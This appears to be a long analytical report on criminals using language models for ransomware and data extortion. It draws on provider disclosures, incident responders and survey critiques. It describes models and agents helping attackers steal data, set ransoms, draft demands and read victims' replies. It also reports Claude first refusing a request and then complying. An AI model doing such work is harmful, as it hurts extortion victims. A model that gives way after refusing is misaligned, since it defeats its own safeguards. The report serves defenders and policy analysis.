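Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method. It also shared technical indicators, which are traces that can help others recognise the same attacker. The full report says these went to "key partners", and the summary says to the relevant authorities.

Investigators apparently found GTG-2002, the first case in Anthropic's report, by searching for it. In its account of a different case, Anthropic mentions that "ad hoc threat hunting" had also uncovered GTG-2002. The automated systems of the time therefore either missed the operator or did not raise an alarm that led to a ban. They did better against a North Korean group that used internet addresses and domains already known to investigators. The systems banned two of the group's four accounts before it had sent any prompts,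 and the group abandoned the other two. A new attacker with a cover story is harder to recognise than a known one.

Three omissions make the case difficult to interpret:

- Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid. At the 15% rate that Coveware reported for data theft alone, two or three of the 17 would have paid, but Coveware's clients had professional help and may have been quite different from these victims.
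- It does not say how often Claude refused. The operator could have met no resistance or dozens of refusals, and these would lead to very different conclusions about the model's training.
- It does not say how long detection took. The summary says that Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but this leaves out the time before the discovery. Since the 17 organisations were affected over a month, the operator probably had weeks.

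The report also does not give the number of the 17 that received a ransom note. It uses the word "potentially", so some of them may have suffered only an attempted intrusion.

### Ransomware for sale

The same report describes GTG-5004, a seller based in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop and market ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a fuller kit and $1,200 for a tool that helps programs avoid detection. Anthropic believes the seller could not have built working malware without Claude.

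This case is about supplying tools to other criminals. Anthropic banned the account and added ways to detect malware on its service. It does not identify any victims of the ransomware or any ransom demands.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of its cases involved attempts to extort money, and a third involved a leak site but no reported ransom demand.

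The first case involved suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the provider to pay. Some affiliates attacked companies that supply online software, because one such company may hold the data of many others. After one of these breaches, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. Such attacks let extortionists threaten to leak the customers' data as well as the supplier's own.

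Claude helped the affiliates navigate unfamiliar systems, build tools for copying data in bulk and process what they had stolen. One breach went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours. Anthropic does not say that Claude chose the ransoms or wrote the demands. One of the attackers also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

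The second case involved GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the actor sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data. The actor later targeted AI companies and tried and failed to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The report describes AI agents searching for weaknesses and exploiting them, but it does not connect Claude with the ransom demand and does not clearly connect it with the data theft.

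GTG-50029, the third, was a French-speaking political activist who targeted European parties, media and think tanks. The actor gained access to at least 14 organisations and prepared their stolen data for a leak site on the Tor network. Claude helped build a search engine in which people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. This resembles searching stolen files for the most damaging material, but the apparent aim here was exposure rather than extortion.

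The table shows which parts of each operation Anthropic attributes to AI.

| Case | Stealing data | Processing stolen data | Proposing a ransom | Writing the demand | Answering the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (2026) | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTG-50020 (2026) | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
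| GTG-50029 (2026) | Yes | Yes | No ransom reported | No ransom reported | No ransom reported |

The newer cases are larger than GTG-2002 but contain less evidence about extortion itself. Anthropic notes that people still made the decisions they cared about most, including whom to attack and how to profit. This gives Claude a smaller role than Anthropic's 2025 description of it as a strategic decision-maker. Experienced extortionists may need less advice on how much to demand.

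All the cyber cases in the 2026 report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. These findings cover only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

### Cases from OpenAI and Google

The criminal cases OpenAI has published mostly concern fraud and malware. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that tried to develop programs for controlling computers remotely and stealing passwords. Extortionists can use such programs, but the case is about preparing for intrusions.

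Two cases from 2026 are closer to extortion because the criminals put pressure on victims in writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that ran a fake dating agency targeting young men in Indonesia. It used messages that people prepared with ChatGPT, as well as an automated chatbot that talked to victims. Anthropic did not report a chatbot talking to victims in GTG-2002. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network in Cambodia whose schemes included posing as law enforcement.

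In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. Google's November 2025 list of AI-enabled malware included PromptLock, the New York University prototype, so a count based on that list would include laboratory work as well as crime.

Google's September 2026 report covered extortion, according to *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary lists extortion among the crimes that attackers were automating with AI agents, but does not specify whether the agents stole the data, read it or wrote to the victims.

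The newest edition, which Google published on November 16, 2026, is mainly about automated intrusions. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that finds newly fixed software flaws and attacks organisations that have not yet installed the fix. Its operators had stolen data and were apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither this article nor *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) mentions a ransom demand, so "fully automated" refers only to the intrusion.

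Otto adds that Google's earlier reports described attackers using AI mainly to speed up work that people still directed, such as summarising stolen data. An extortionist could use those summaries to choose which files to threaten to publish. Markovic says financially motivated criminals are also experimenting with automated attack tools. These tools could eventually lead to more data thefts, and so to more extortion attempts.

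### Do the cases show a new kind of crime?

Anthropic and OpenAI interpreted their 2025 cases differently. Anthropic called GTG-2002 a fundamental shift in how criminals could scale their operations. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, and that its models were not giving them new offensive abilities.

Even in Anthropic's case, OpenAI's description fits the extortion stage fairly well, since deadlines, threats to tell regulators and sales of stolen data all existed before chatbots. But speed can matter a great deal to a lone criminal, who might otherwise lack the time to read thousands of documents from each victim. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that the attacks were familiar and that their economics had changed, which is more convincing than its earlier claim.

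None of the reports measures this change in the extortion stage. To estimate uplift, a researcher would need to know what the GTG-2002 operator could have earned with ordinary software, old ransom notes and perhaps a hired helper. Anthropic's investigators saw the operator's requests, so its statement that the attacks would otherwise have needed a team is an informed judgment, but it is not based on a comparison.

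### How far to trust providers' reports

A provider can see how a ransom note was produced, while a victim sees only the finished message and can at best guess from its style whether a model wrote it. Anthropic could see the operator's false explanation and profit plans, which the operator had no reason to show a victim. Its report is therefore strong evidence that a criminal used a commercial model to plan an extortion, but weak evidence of how well the plan worked.

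Providers usually cannot see how people use a model's output elsewhere. In its 2026 section on propaganda campaigns, Anthropic acknowledges that it relies on outside sources once a campaign goes live, because it can no longer observe the campaign itself. The same is probably true of extortion when the negotiation takes place in a gang's own chat window and the victim pays in Bitcoin.

A provider may also see only part of the work. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. One company might therefore see a request to summarise financial records and another a request to write a stern letter, and neither would recognise the extortion. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicts that leading gangs will favour open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can watch them. Providers' reports may never include some of the criminals that outside investigators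 describe, such as FulcrumSec, a group that, according to Lawfare, uses AI to analyse stolen data and find leverage.

Some attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used digital keys stolen from its customers, so their activity appeared to come from legitimate businesses. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. These periods give some idea of how long misuse can continue, but they don't show precisely how long detection took.

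The published cases were also deliberately chosen to be unusual. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, but it has described only a small number of groups in detail. It says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A request for help with the grammar of a ransom note would be unlikely to be included, even if such requests were far more common.

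Reporting a dramatic case of misuse can make a company's model look powerful and the company look vigilant, but reporting a high rate of successful misuse would be embarrassing. Anthropic's failure to publish refusal figures for GTG-2002 is therefore a serious gap. The company has been more open about some other failures. In 2026 it admitted that Claude had helped with surveillance work across many sessions in one case, and in another had initially refused a request and then complied. These admissions are more credible than general assurances because Anthropic had an obvious reason to leave them out.

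Most of the extortion work documented in these reports was done with Claude, although it did well in the audits of phishing and violence. But Anthropic has published more detail about extortion than its competitors, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have no problem. The number of published cases is therefore a poor basis for ranking providers.

News coverage adds little independent support for the providers' accounts. The Japan Times repeated the number of victims and the range of demands in the GTG-2002 case, but attributed them to Anthropic. Anthropic does not name any victim or police force that confirmed its account. Outside leads help in some investigations. WhatsApp, for example, alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian scam network. Google can also draw on the work of Mandiant, its incident response unit. Its evidence for the automated attacks of November 2026 came from a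 server that the attackers had left exposed. Google can collect both kinds of evidence whichever company's model the criminals used.

Providers could make their reports much more useful without publishing real ransom notes. For each extortion case, they could state how many requests the model refused and how many it fulfilled, how long after the first harmful request they banned the account, and whether any victim is known to have paid.

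## What incident responders have seen in real negotiations

AI providers can see how a criminal used a model, but incident responders and professional negotiators usually have to infer it from the messages that reach the victim. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), published in July, describes two such cases, one involving the data-extortion group FulcrumSec and the other the ransomware gang DragonForce.

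### FulcrumSec's explanation of a stolen database

FulcrumSec steals data, mainly from cloud services, and threatens to publish it, but does not encrypt files. GuidePoint first observed the group in October 2025 and says the group has claimed 21 victims.

FulcrumSec stole a large, complicated customer database from one company. During the negotiation, it sent the company a step-by-step explanation of how to match records across tables and build a full profile of each customer, including bank details and loan history. It also explained why the company's attempts to disguise some of the data had failed. GuidePoint published a re-creation of the message with identifying details removed, so outsiders cannot examine the original.

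GuidePoint observed the explanation and how quickly the negotiation moved. It inferred that the group had put the data through an unidentified language model and had also used a model to write its messages. It gives three grounds:

- The analysis was more complex than FulcrumSec's known abilities would suggest.
- The language was unusually precise.
- The negotiation was too short for a person to have untangled the database.

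GuidePoint accepts that someone with inside knowledge of the database, or plenty of time to study it, could have produced the same analysis without a model.

The argument about time is weaker than it looks, because an extortionist can start reading stolen files immediately, possibly weeks before contacting the victim. In the re-created message, the extortionist also tells the victim that linking the records was "trivial" because nearly every table shared one key. That may be a boast, but if it is true, an experienced database analyst might not have needed long to link them.

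The conclusion is still probably right, because FulcrumSec says that it uses AI. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes the group's attack on the technology company Avnet in October 2025. FulcrumSec claimed that it had stolen an OpenAI key from Avnet and used it to pay for ChatGPT to summarise Avnet's own data. The group may have invented this detail to humiliate Avnet. But it also gave the malware researchers at vx-underground a complete list of the stolen files and a breakdown of their contents, which would have been tedious to prepare by hand.

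Knowing the stolen files well can help an extortionist defend its ransom demand. GuidePoint notes that most gangs set a ransom using business databases such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. A victim can answer that those figures are out of date or that it has no cash. FulcrumSec instead based its demand on the data it had stolen, which shifted the argument from what the company could afford to how much a leak would hurt it. GuidePoint says this gave the group little reason to move from its opening demand, but does not report the amount or whether the victim paid.

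### The $25 million demand to Novo Nordisk

FulcrumSec used a similar argument against Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. According to Uren, the group claimed to have stolen 1.3 terabytes of data, including information on five undisclosed drug programmes and private AI models for drug discovery. It demanded $25 million. It told the website DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed the stolen models and that the data could save competitors three to five years of development.

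Novo Nordisk's annual sales run to tens of billions of dollars, so the demand was far below the 1% to 5% of revenue that gangs commonly ask for. FulcrumSec may have chosen the figure by estimating the value of the research, but nobody outside the group has shown that the agents' analysis affected the figure. A high demand also doesn't show that a gang used a model. Information Age reports that Novo Nordisk received a separate demand for $50 million at about the same time, over a smaller set of data. It may have come from TheUSERS007, a hacker who also claimed to have broken into the company, according to HIPAA Journal.

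FulcrumSec's negotiation with Novo Nordisk over a $25 million ransom failed. The two sides began talking on June 1, and the group began leaking files on June 15 after the company refused to pay, according to Paganini (2026) in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*. Sellers reports in *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with $25 million ransom demand* that FulcrumSec then explored private sales of the data.

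Insurance Journal (2026) reports that FulcrumSec held back information on thousands of employees and physicians, about 11,500 pseudonymised trial patients, and systems used in Novo Nordisk's factories. The group called this a "harm-reduction strategy". It may also have kept the data to sell or to use in another demand.

Novo Nordisk confirmed that intruders had reached some of its systems and exposed pseudonymised trial data, but did not confirm the full extent of the theft. Thomas Willkan of the security company Lab-1, who has followed FulcrumSec closely, told Insurance Journal that the group's claims are usually reliable. His assessment lends some support to the group's account of the theft, but much less to its account of the AI agents, which no victim could check.

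FulcrumSec remained active after the refusal. By late August it was claiming to have taken 86 gigabytes of customer and booking data from a British airport operator, according to *FulcrumSec Hackers Claim Manchester Airports Group Data Breach* (Waqas, 2026).

### DragonForce's supposed lawyers

GuidePoint saw DragonForce, a ransomware-as-a-service operation, claim to have lawyers on staff, both in negotiations and in advertisements for new affiliates. The claim pressures victims by suggesting that the gang understands which authorities they must notify and what a leak could cost them in court.

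GuidePoint infers that the claim is almost certainly false and that the "lawyer" is a language model. It reasons that a criminal gang is unlikely to employ lawyers who know data protection law in many countries, and that models are good at making statements sound plausible. It does not quote any of the gang's legal arguments or point to anything in them that suggests a model wrote them.

DragonForce may instead be bluffing without any legal help, or it may buy advice. Dave Ross, the threat analyst quoted in the first section, says extortion groups can get legal analysis from other criminals. The evidence that DragonForce used a language model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that FulcrumSec did. Cybersecurity Dive and Uren both reported GuidePoint's conclusion about DragonForce, but neither added evidence for it.

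Lawyers at the firm Kennedys said that established gangs had begun sending victims AI-generated reports on the stolen data and the legal trouble it could cause (Snape, 2026, *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*). Arran Roberts, a partner, said in July that the firm had only really begun to see these reports in the previous couple of months. His colleague Alexandra O'Hare said they were not yet widespread. One report she had seen quoted the highest penalties regulators could theoretically impose, but left out the type of data involved and the mitigating factors regulators normally consider.

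A threat like this works best in the first days after an attack, when the victim does not yet know what the attacker took and its lawyers and investigators have not yet checked the threat. A model can quickly name the laws that apply to a hospital in one country or a bank in another, and an executive may not be able to tell whether the warning is exaggerated.

Even here, the use of AI is partly an inference. Roberts said his firm did not know how the attackers had produced the reports, or whether they had the documents they described. The reports might be based on assumptions about what such a company would normally hold.

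### An AI agent that read the victim's reply

The most direct evidence of a model being used during a negotiation comes from an attack on a large Israeli company. Gambit Security researchers uncovered the attack, and Channel 12 made it public in November 2026. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), Russian hackers stole about half a million files, including financial reports and bank details, then asked an AI agent to study the company's finances and estimate how much they could demand. The agent estimated about $500,000 and helped draft the demand.

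The company's representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to that. He said that experts had put the usual cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to negotiate. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which interpreted it as a sign that the company was open to a deal and advised them to present the payment as "insurance" against the damage from a leak, rather than as a penalty.

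Anthropic did not report this step of interpreting and answering a victim's reply in GTG-2002 or its other extortion cases. The Gambit researchers also appear to have seen the hackers' requests to the agent and its answers, so they did not have to guess from the style of the messages. The article does not explain how they obtained this material, name the model or report whether the company paid.

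The advice was fairly ordinary. The representative had openly offered to negotiate, so the agent needed little insight to notice this, and gangs were already presenting ransoms as payment for a service. The $500,000 estimate may have been more useful to hackers who could not read the accounts themselves. But, as in GTG-2002, it was an estimate of what the company could afford rather than what it would pay.

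### Tools that gangs advertise

Some gangs advertise AI tools for extortion, but the advertisements are weaker evidence than an actual negotiation because gangs have good reason to exaggerate when they want to recruit affiliates or frighten victims.

#### GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot

GLOBAL GROUP is the gang mentioned earlier that sent victims to a chatbot. Büyükkaya (2025), in *GLOBAL GROUP*, a report for the security company EclecticIQ, described it as a new ransomware service with AI-driven negotiation. Someone using the name "$$$" began promoting it on a criminal forum on June 2, 2025. By July 14 it had listed 17 victims, according to CyberInsider.

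A second company, Picus Security, examined the gang's malware and infrastructure, and IT Brew summarised its findings. Victims reach the chatbot through a portal on the Tor network, where they can upload encrypted files to test decryption while a timer counts down. Affiliates can watch the conversation and step in. Transcripts showed demands of up to $1 million.

Picus found little else new. It concluded that GLOBAL GROUP was a rebranding of two older ransomware operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. The rebranded service needed to attract affiliates, and a chatbot would have been a useful selling point even if few of them used it.

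Grayson North of GuidePoint told IT Brew in 2025 that he had seen messages that felt as if a language model had written them, but had never encountered a chatbot that negotiated. He thought gangs were still weighing the benefits against the difficulty of training a model on their own machines.

James Turgal, the Optiv adviser who had seen a few gangs automate their side, goes further in SC Media's *How AI has changed ransomware negotiations*, writing that gangs are using AI chatbots in real operations. Most of his examples don't support this. LockBit's live chat had human operators posing as support staff, and for several other gangs he mentions only scripted replies and "bot-like templates". Two of the gangs he lists, DarkSide and BlackMatter, shut down before ChatGPT existed. GLOBAL GROUP is his only example of an AI chatbot that talks to victims. Picus' findings are reasonable evidence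 that this chatbot existed, but no public account shows it handling a negotiation from the first message to payment.

#### TITAN's ransom calculator

TITAN is a small gang that appeared in April 2026. In October, researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies described its claims to Самусенко (*ИИ-вымогатели*, 2026). TITAN says its AI system sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds the files that would most damage the victim's reputation, and looks for signs of tax evasion. The gang says the system then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly pay. It also says the system runs on the gang's own infrastructure and processes up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour.

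TITAN's claims were public by August, when Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the gang also advertised assessments under more than 50 privacy frameworks and ready-made notices to tax agencies, data protection authorities and the media. Breached.company (2026) calls this a marketing claim and notes that nobody has independently validated any of it.

The speed is doubtful if a language model has to process everything. Models process text in fragments called tokens, which average about four characters in English. If all 700 gigabytes were plain text, the model would have to process about 175 billion tokens in an hour, or nearly 50 million a second, far more than a small gang's servers could plausibly manage. The figure is more believable if most of the data is images and other bulky files, or if simpler software discards most documents first.

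IntelFusions' *Small ransomware crew Titan turns its aim on Italy* (2026) counted 24 extortion claims by the TITAN gang in ten countries. Nine of them named Italian companies that the gang listed on a single day in August, and none of those companies had publicly confirmed an attack.

Positive Technologies also described leaked chats in which members of The Gentlemen, the second most active ransomware group in GuidePoint's second-quarter figures, discussed using their own models to find valuable stolen files. They were not advertising to anyone in those chats, so their interest was probably genuine, but the chats do not establish that they used models this way against a victim.

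### Language as a clue to who is writing

Analysts used to treat imperfect English as a rough clue to where an attacker came from. Even machine translation left recognisable traces, according to GuidePoint, but language models reduce or remove them. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* argues that AI-written messages in several languages can also make small groups look more organised than they are.

A victim needs to know which gang it is dealing with so that it can check whether the gang is under sanctions and judge from the gang's past conduct whether it will keep a promise or carry out a threat.

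But good English is poor evidence that a model wrote a message. GuidePoint treats FulcrumSec's clear English as a sign of AI because it compares the group with non-native speakers. In the same report, GuidePoint notes the group's British spelling and Western cultural references and suggests that it may include English speakers, who may not need a model to write clearly. The spelling is not a reliable clue either, because a model will use British spelling if asked.

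Investigators can still use other evidence to identify attackers whose writing style changes. Picus linked GLOBAL GROUP to earlier operations through its malware and infrastructure, and investigators can also follow Bitcoin payments. This evidence is most useful when the attacker encrypts files. A group that only steals data leaves no encryption program to compare, so losing writing style as a clue probably matters more there.

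Some habits of style may also remain. FulcrumSec, for example, repeatedly calls breaches a disgrace or the worst it has ever seen, and gives its leak pages mocking titles. An analyst could look for the same habits elsewhere, but another gang could easily copy them, with or without a model.

### What responders advise victims to do

GuidePoint recommends that organisations have cyber insurance, legal counsel and an up-to-date response plan, and that they know what data they hold. It also recommends having trained professionals negotiate because they can tell routine bluffs from credible threats. GuidePoint sells this service, so it has a financial interest in this advice. Whoever negotiates, a victim that knows what data it holds can check an attacker's description of the stolen files.

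The Kennedys lawyers advise victims to treat an attacker's legal report as a lead, not a finding. If it mentions a specific folder, investigators know where to look first, and the company can prepare for notices it may have to send. The lawyers warn against notifying individuals before the company understands whose data the attackers took, because recipients will immediately ask what was in the stolen files and the company may not be able to answer. The main concern of Snape's article is that a hasty response can make a claim more expensive for insurers.

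A company may have to notify a regulator while it is still working out which customers to contact. GuidePoint notes that American banks must tell their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a notifiable incident has occurred. Listed financial companies have four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. A victim's own lawyers should set the timetable for notification, because an extortionist gains from making every deadline seem immediate.

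If a chatbot is answering for the gang, North would use much the same methods as with a person. He would ask for a list of the stolen files or proof that the gang has a particular file, and he might ask to speak to a human. He does not recommend trying to trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions, and he expects negotiators to send only messages the client has approved.

Turgal wants victims to use AI as well. He suggests it could analyse the attacker's tone, predict a likely settlement, propose counteroffers and prolong the talks while technicians work, but he gives no results from a real case. Sygnia warns against stringing attackers along, which counts against prolonging the talks.

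Responders also disagree about how much backups help. After the Israeli case, a Gambit researcher recommended them as one of the best defences once attackers have stolen data. GuidePoint points out that restoring systems doesn't stop a group such as FulcrumSec from publishing files, and it is clearly right about attacks that involve only theft. For those attacks, GuidePoint mainly advises protecting cloud accounts and replacing exposed passwords and keys. Positive Technologies recommends classifying sensitive files in advance and watching for large transfers out of the network. GuidePoint and Positive Technologies both sell security services or products.

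Hiring a professional negotiator has its own risks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in October 2026 that American investigators had identified executives at two negotiation firms who had unusually close relations with the ShinyHunters extortion group. Sources said that one of them had helped to run a website that pressured victims to pay. *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the site targeted nearly 100 organisations. These are suspicions rather than convictions, but a negotiator may know the most a client would pay, which an extortionist wants to find out. Organisations have good reason to check a firm's record and how it earns its fees, preferably before an attack.

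### Do victims pay more when attackers use a model?

No published data show that using AI helps gangs get paid. GuidePoint's two case studies include no payments, the best-documented FulcrumSec demand ended in a refusal, and the outcome of the Israeli negotiation is unknown. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce do sometimes get paid, but does not compare their income with that of similar gangs that don't use AI.

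GuidePoint does report payments to two large ransomware gangs, Akira and Qilin, in the first half of 2025 and of 2026.

| Gang and period | Payments | Total | Average payment | Victims listed on leak site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira, first half of 2025 | 78 | Over $42 million | About $540,000 | Not given |
| Akira, first half of 2026 | 39 | $8.7 million | $223,000 | Not given |
| Qilin, first half of 2025 | 65 | $26.8 million | $413,000 | 326 |
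| Qilin, first half of 2026 | 43 | $19.9 million | $463,000 | 659 |

Akira's average for 2025 is the total divided by the number of payments. GuidePoint's text gives $413,000, which does not match GuidePoint's own totals and is the same as Qilin's average.

Qilin's average payment rose by about 12%, but GuidePoint does not report that Qilin or Akira used a model to negotiate. It attributes Akira's fall mainly to the end of a campaign that exploited a flaw in one company's network devices. It suggests that Qilin's attacks may do too little damage to make victims pay, for example because backups survive. A gang's income can therefore change considerably for reasons unrelated to how it writes to victims.

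Attackers can also get very large payments through ordinary persuasion. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group allegedly took that sum from 27 law firms in six months using phone calls and deception. That would average about $7.7 million per firm. Law firms hold their clients' secrets, which probably explains much of the sum.

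Using AI has not guaranteed payment either. Uren describes a hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of several models, and another in Ethiopia who attacked at least 14 companies. Both struggled to turn their access into money. The security company Sysdig found an extortion program, JADEPUFFER, that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER did not keep the keys needed to restore the victim's files, so paying would not have recovered them. Its ransom note gave a payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation, so the money would not have reached the attacker.

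Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to break in, while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. The cases fit this conclusion, but they do not show that the model caused the difference in outcomes, because FulcrumSec and DragonForce also had more experience of extortion than the lone hackers.

A fair test would compare negotiations with similar victims, stolen data and opening demands, some with good evidence that the attacker used a model and some without. Matching the data would be especially important because a gang has most reason to use a model when it has stolen many sensitive files, and victims might pay more to protect those files even if a person had read them instead. Negotiating firms are best placed to collect such records, but they would first need a more reliable way to recognise a model's work than the quality of its English.

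## How common AI-assisted extortion is and how well it pays

Two widely reported counts suggest that AI plays a part in more than 80% of ransomware attacks, but neither measured how often extortionists use a model to value stolen files, set a ransom or write to a victim.

### The 84% figure

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported in October that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

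Semperis, a security company, commissioned the survey. Its *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025) describes the company as a provider of AI-powered identity security, which protects the systems that manage accounts and passwords. The report finds AI in 84% of attacks and compromised identity systems in 87%, and these findings help the company advertise its products.

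The report's summary defines the link to AI only by saying that attackers "weaponized AI in some way". It also says that an "AI-based" attack had hit 40% of respondents, and that 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. The headline figure of 84% equals the sum of these two narrower figures, so it was probably calculated by adding them. That would be correct only if no respondent belonged to both groups. If the groups overlapped, the true share could be as low as 44%.

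The 44% can also include attackers who exploited a company's AI without using a model of their own, for example by stealing a password and copying the records in its customer-service chatbot. The 40% is therefore a better guide to how many victims thought their attackers used AI, though it doesn't separate the use of AI to break in from its use for extortion.

Semperis reports that 84% of attacks involved AI, while CBS News reports that 84% of victims experienced such attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several attacks within a year. Suppose 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them noticed AI in just one. AI would then have affected 84% of the victims but only 28% of the attacks (84 of 300).

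Respondents also had to know what their attackers had used, which even professional negotiators usually have to infer. In other answers, 19% reported physical intrusion by attackers and 23% reported swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency report to send police to a person's location. These rates are surprisingly high for a crime that gangs can commit from another country. They may be accurate, but case records would help to check them.

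Proofpoint (2026), another security vendor, surveyed 953 professionals in 12 countries. Of the organisations hit by ransomware, 65% said AI had made the attack more effective, but a reliable answer would require knowing how the attack would have gone without AI. In the same survey, 37% of those who paid faced further demands. In the police and response-firm cases from 2019 to 2023, at least nine of 119 payers (about 8%) did. Gangs may have become less honest since then, but the gap could also come from comparing a survey with case records.

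### The 80% paper

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, reached a similar percentage by a different method. They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to groups that used AI. Two of the four worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company.

They labelled eight groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, including 815 by LockBit, without looking for AI in each attack. LockBit's affiliates ran their own negotiations, so even solid evidence that one had used a chatbot would reveal little about the others.

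The labels have weak support. The paper cites one reference for each of the eight groups, and only two of their titles mention AI. One concerns FunkSec, which accounted for just 74 attacks. The other describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the paper counts 314 Akira attacks from 2024.

The total of 2,811 attacks is also misleading, because it equals the 2024 attacks of just ten groups listed in a later table of the paper. Siegel and colleagues present it as all the ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024. The 539 attacks not counted as AI-enabled equal the combined total for two of those groups, Play and Medusa. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the other eight groups' share of attacks by the ten selected groups. The total leaves out every other gang, and including those without an AI label would have lowered the percentage.

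The paper also treats some ordinary criminal methods as AI. It presents REvil's practice of fitting the ransom to a victim's finances as a feature of AI-powered ransomware, although gangs can do this by looking up a company's revenue. It also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered.

According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper's findings "almost complete nonsense" and said it had no evidence that the groups used AI. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods. MIT Sloan then took the paper off its website and posted a note that an update was under way.

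Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points claim much less than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* went further and said AI was "automating over 80% of ransomware operations". The count could not support that claim even if all eight labels were right, because a group can use AI for one small task and do the rest by hand.

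### The case that AI only speeds up extortion

SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, concluded in December 2025 that language models were accelerating ransomware without transforming it, and found no new category of attack. Criminals were using models for much the same work as ordinary businesses, such as writing, translating and sorting documents. For example, a Russian-speaking attacker might overlook a file named "Fatura" or "Rechnung", Turkish and German for "invoice", but a model would recognise both. This helps a gang work in more countries.

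SentinelOne also argues that some changes in the ransomware trade began before chatbots became widely available. For example, police pressure and sanctions had weakened the largest gangs, and small, short-lived crews had taken their place. Models are speeding up that change by making it easier for less skilled criminals to start.

The evidence is limited, as SentinelOne acknowledges. Most of it comes from AI providers' own reports, and a little comes from victims who find traces of a model after an attack. A few cases such as GTG-2002 are not enough to show that AI has revolutionised extortion, but the lack of evidence also limits confidence in SentinelOne's own conclusion. SentinelOne describes the gains in speed, volume and languages as "measurable" but gives no measurements.

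Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl reach a similar conclusion from the history of cybercrime in *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They argue that new business methods have changed ransomware more than new technology has. Modern ransomware took off in the late 2010s using many techniques that banking malware had relied on for nearly a decade. The profits came from attacking organisations instead of individuals, tailoring demands to each victim, dividing the work among specialists and collecting payment in cryptocurrency. Gangs also built brands, which helped victims trust them to keep a bargain.

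Lyne and MacColl add that AI that finds more software flaws may not lead to many more ransoms, because gangs are not limited by a shortage of victims. They cite the gang Cl0p, which used a flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer software to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, then showed signs of struggling to manage so many.

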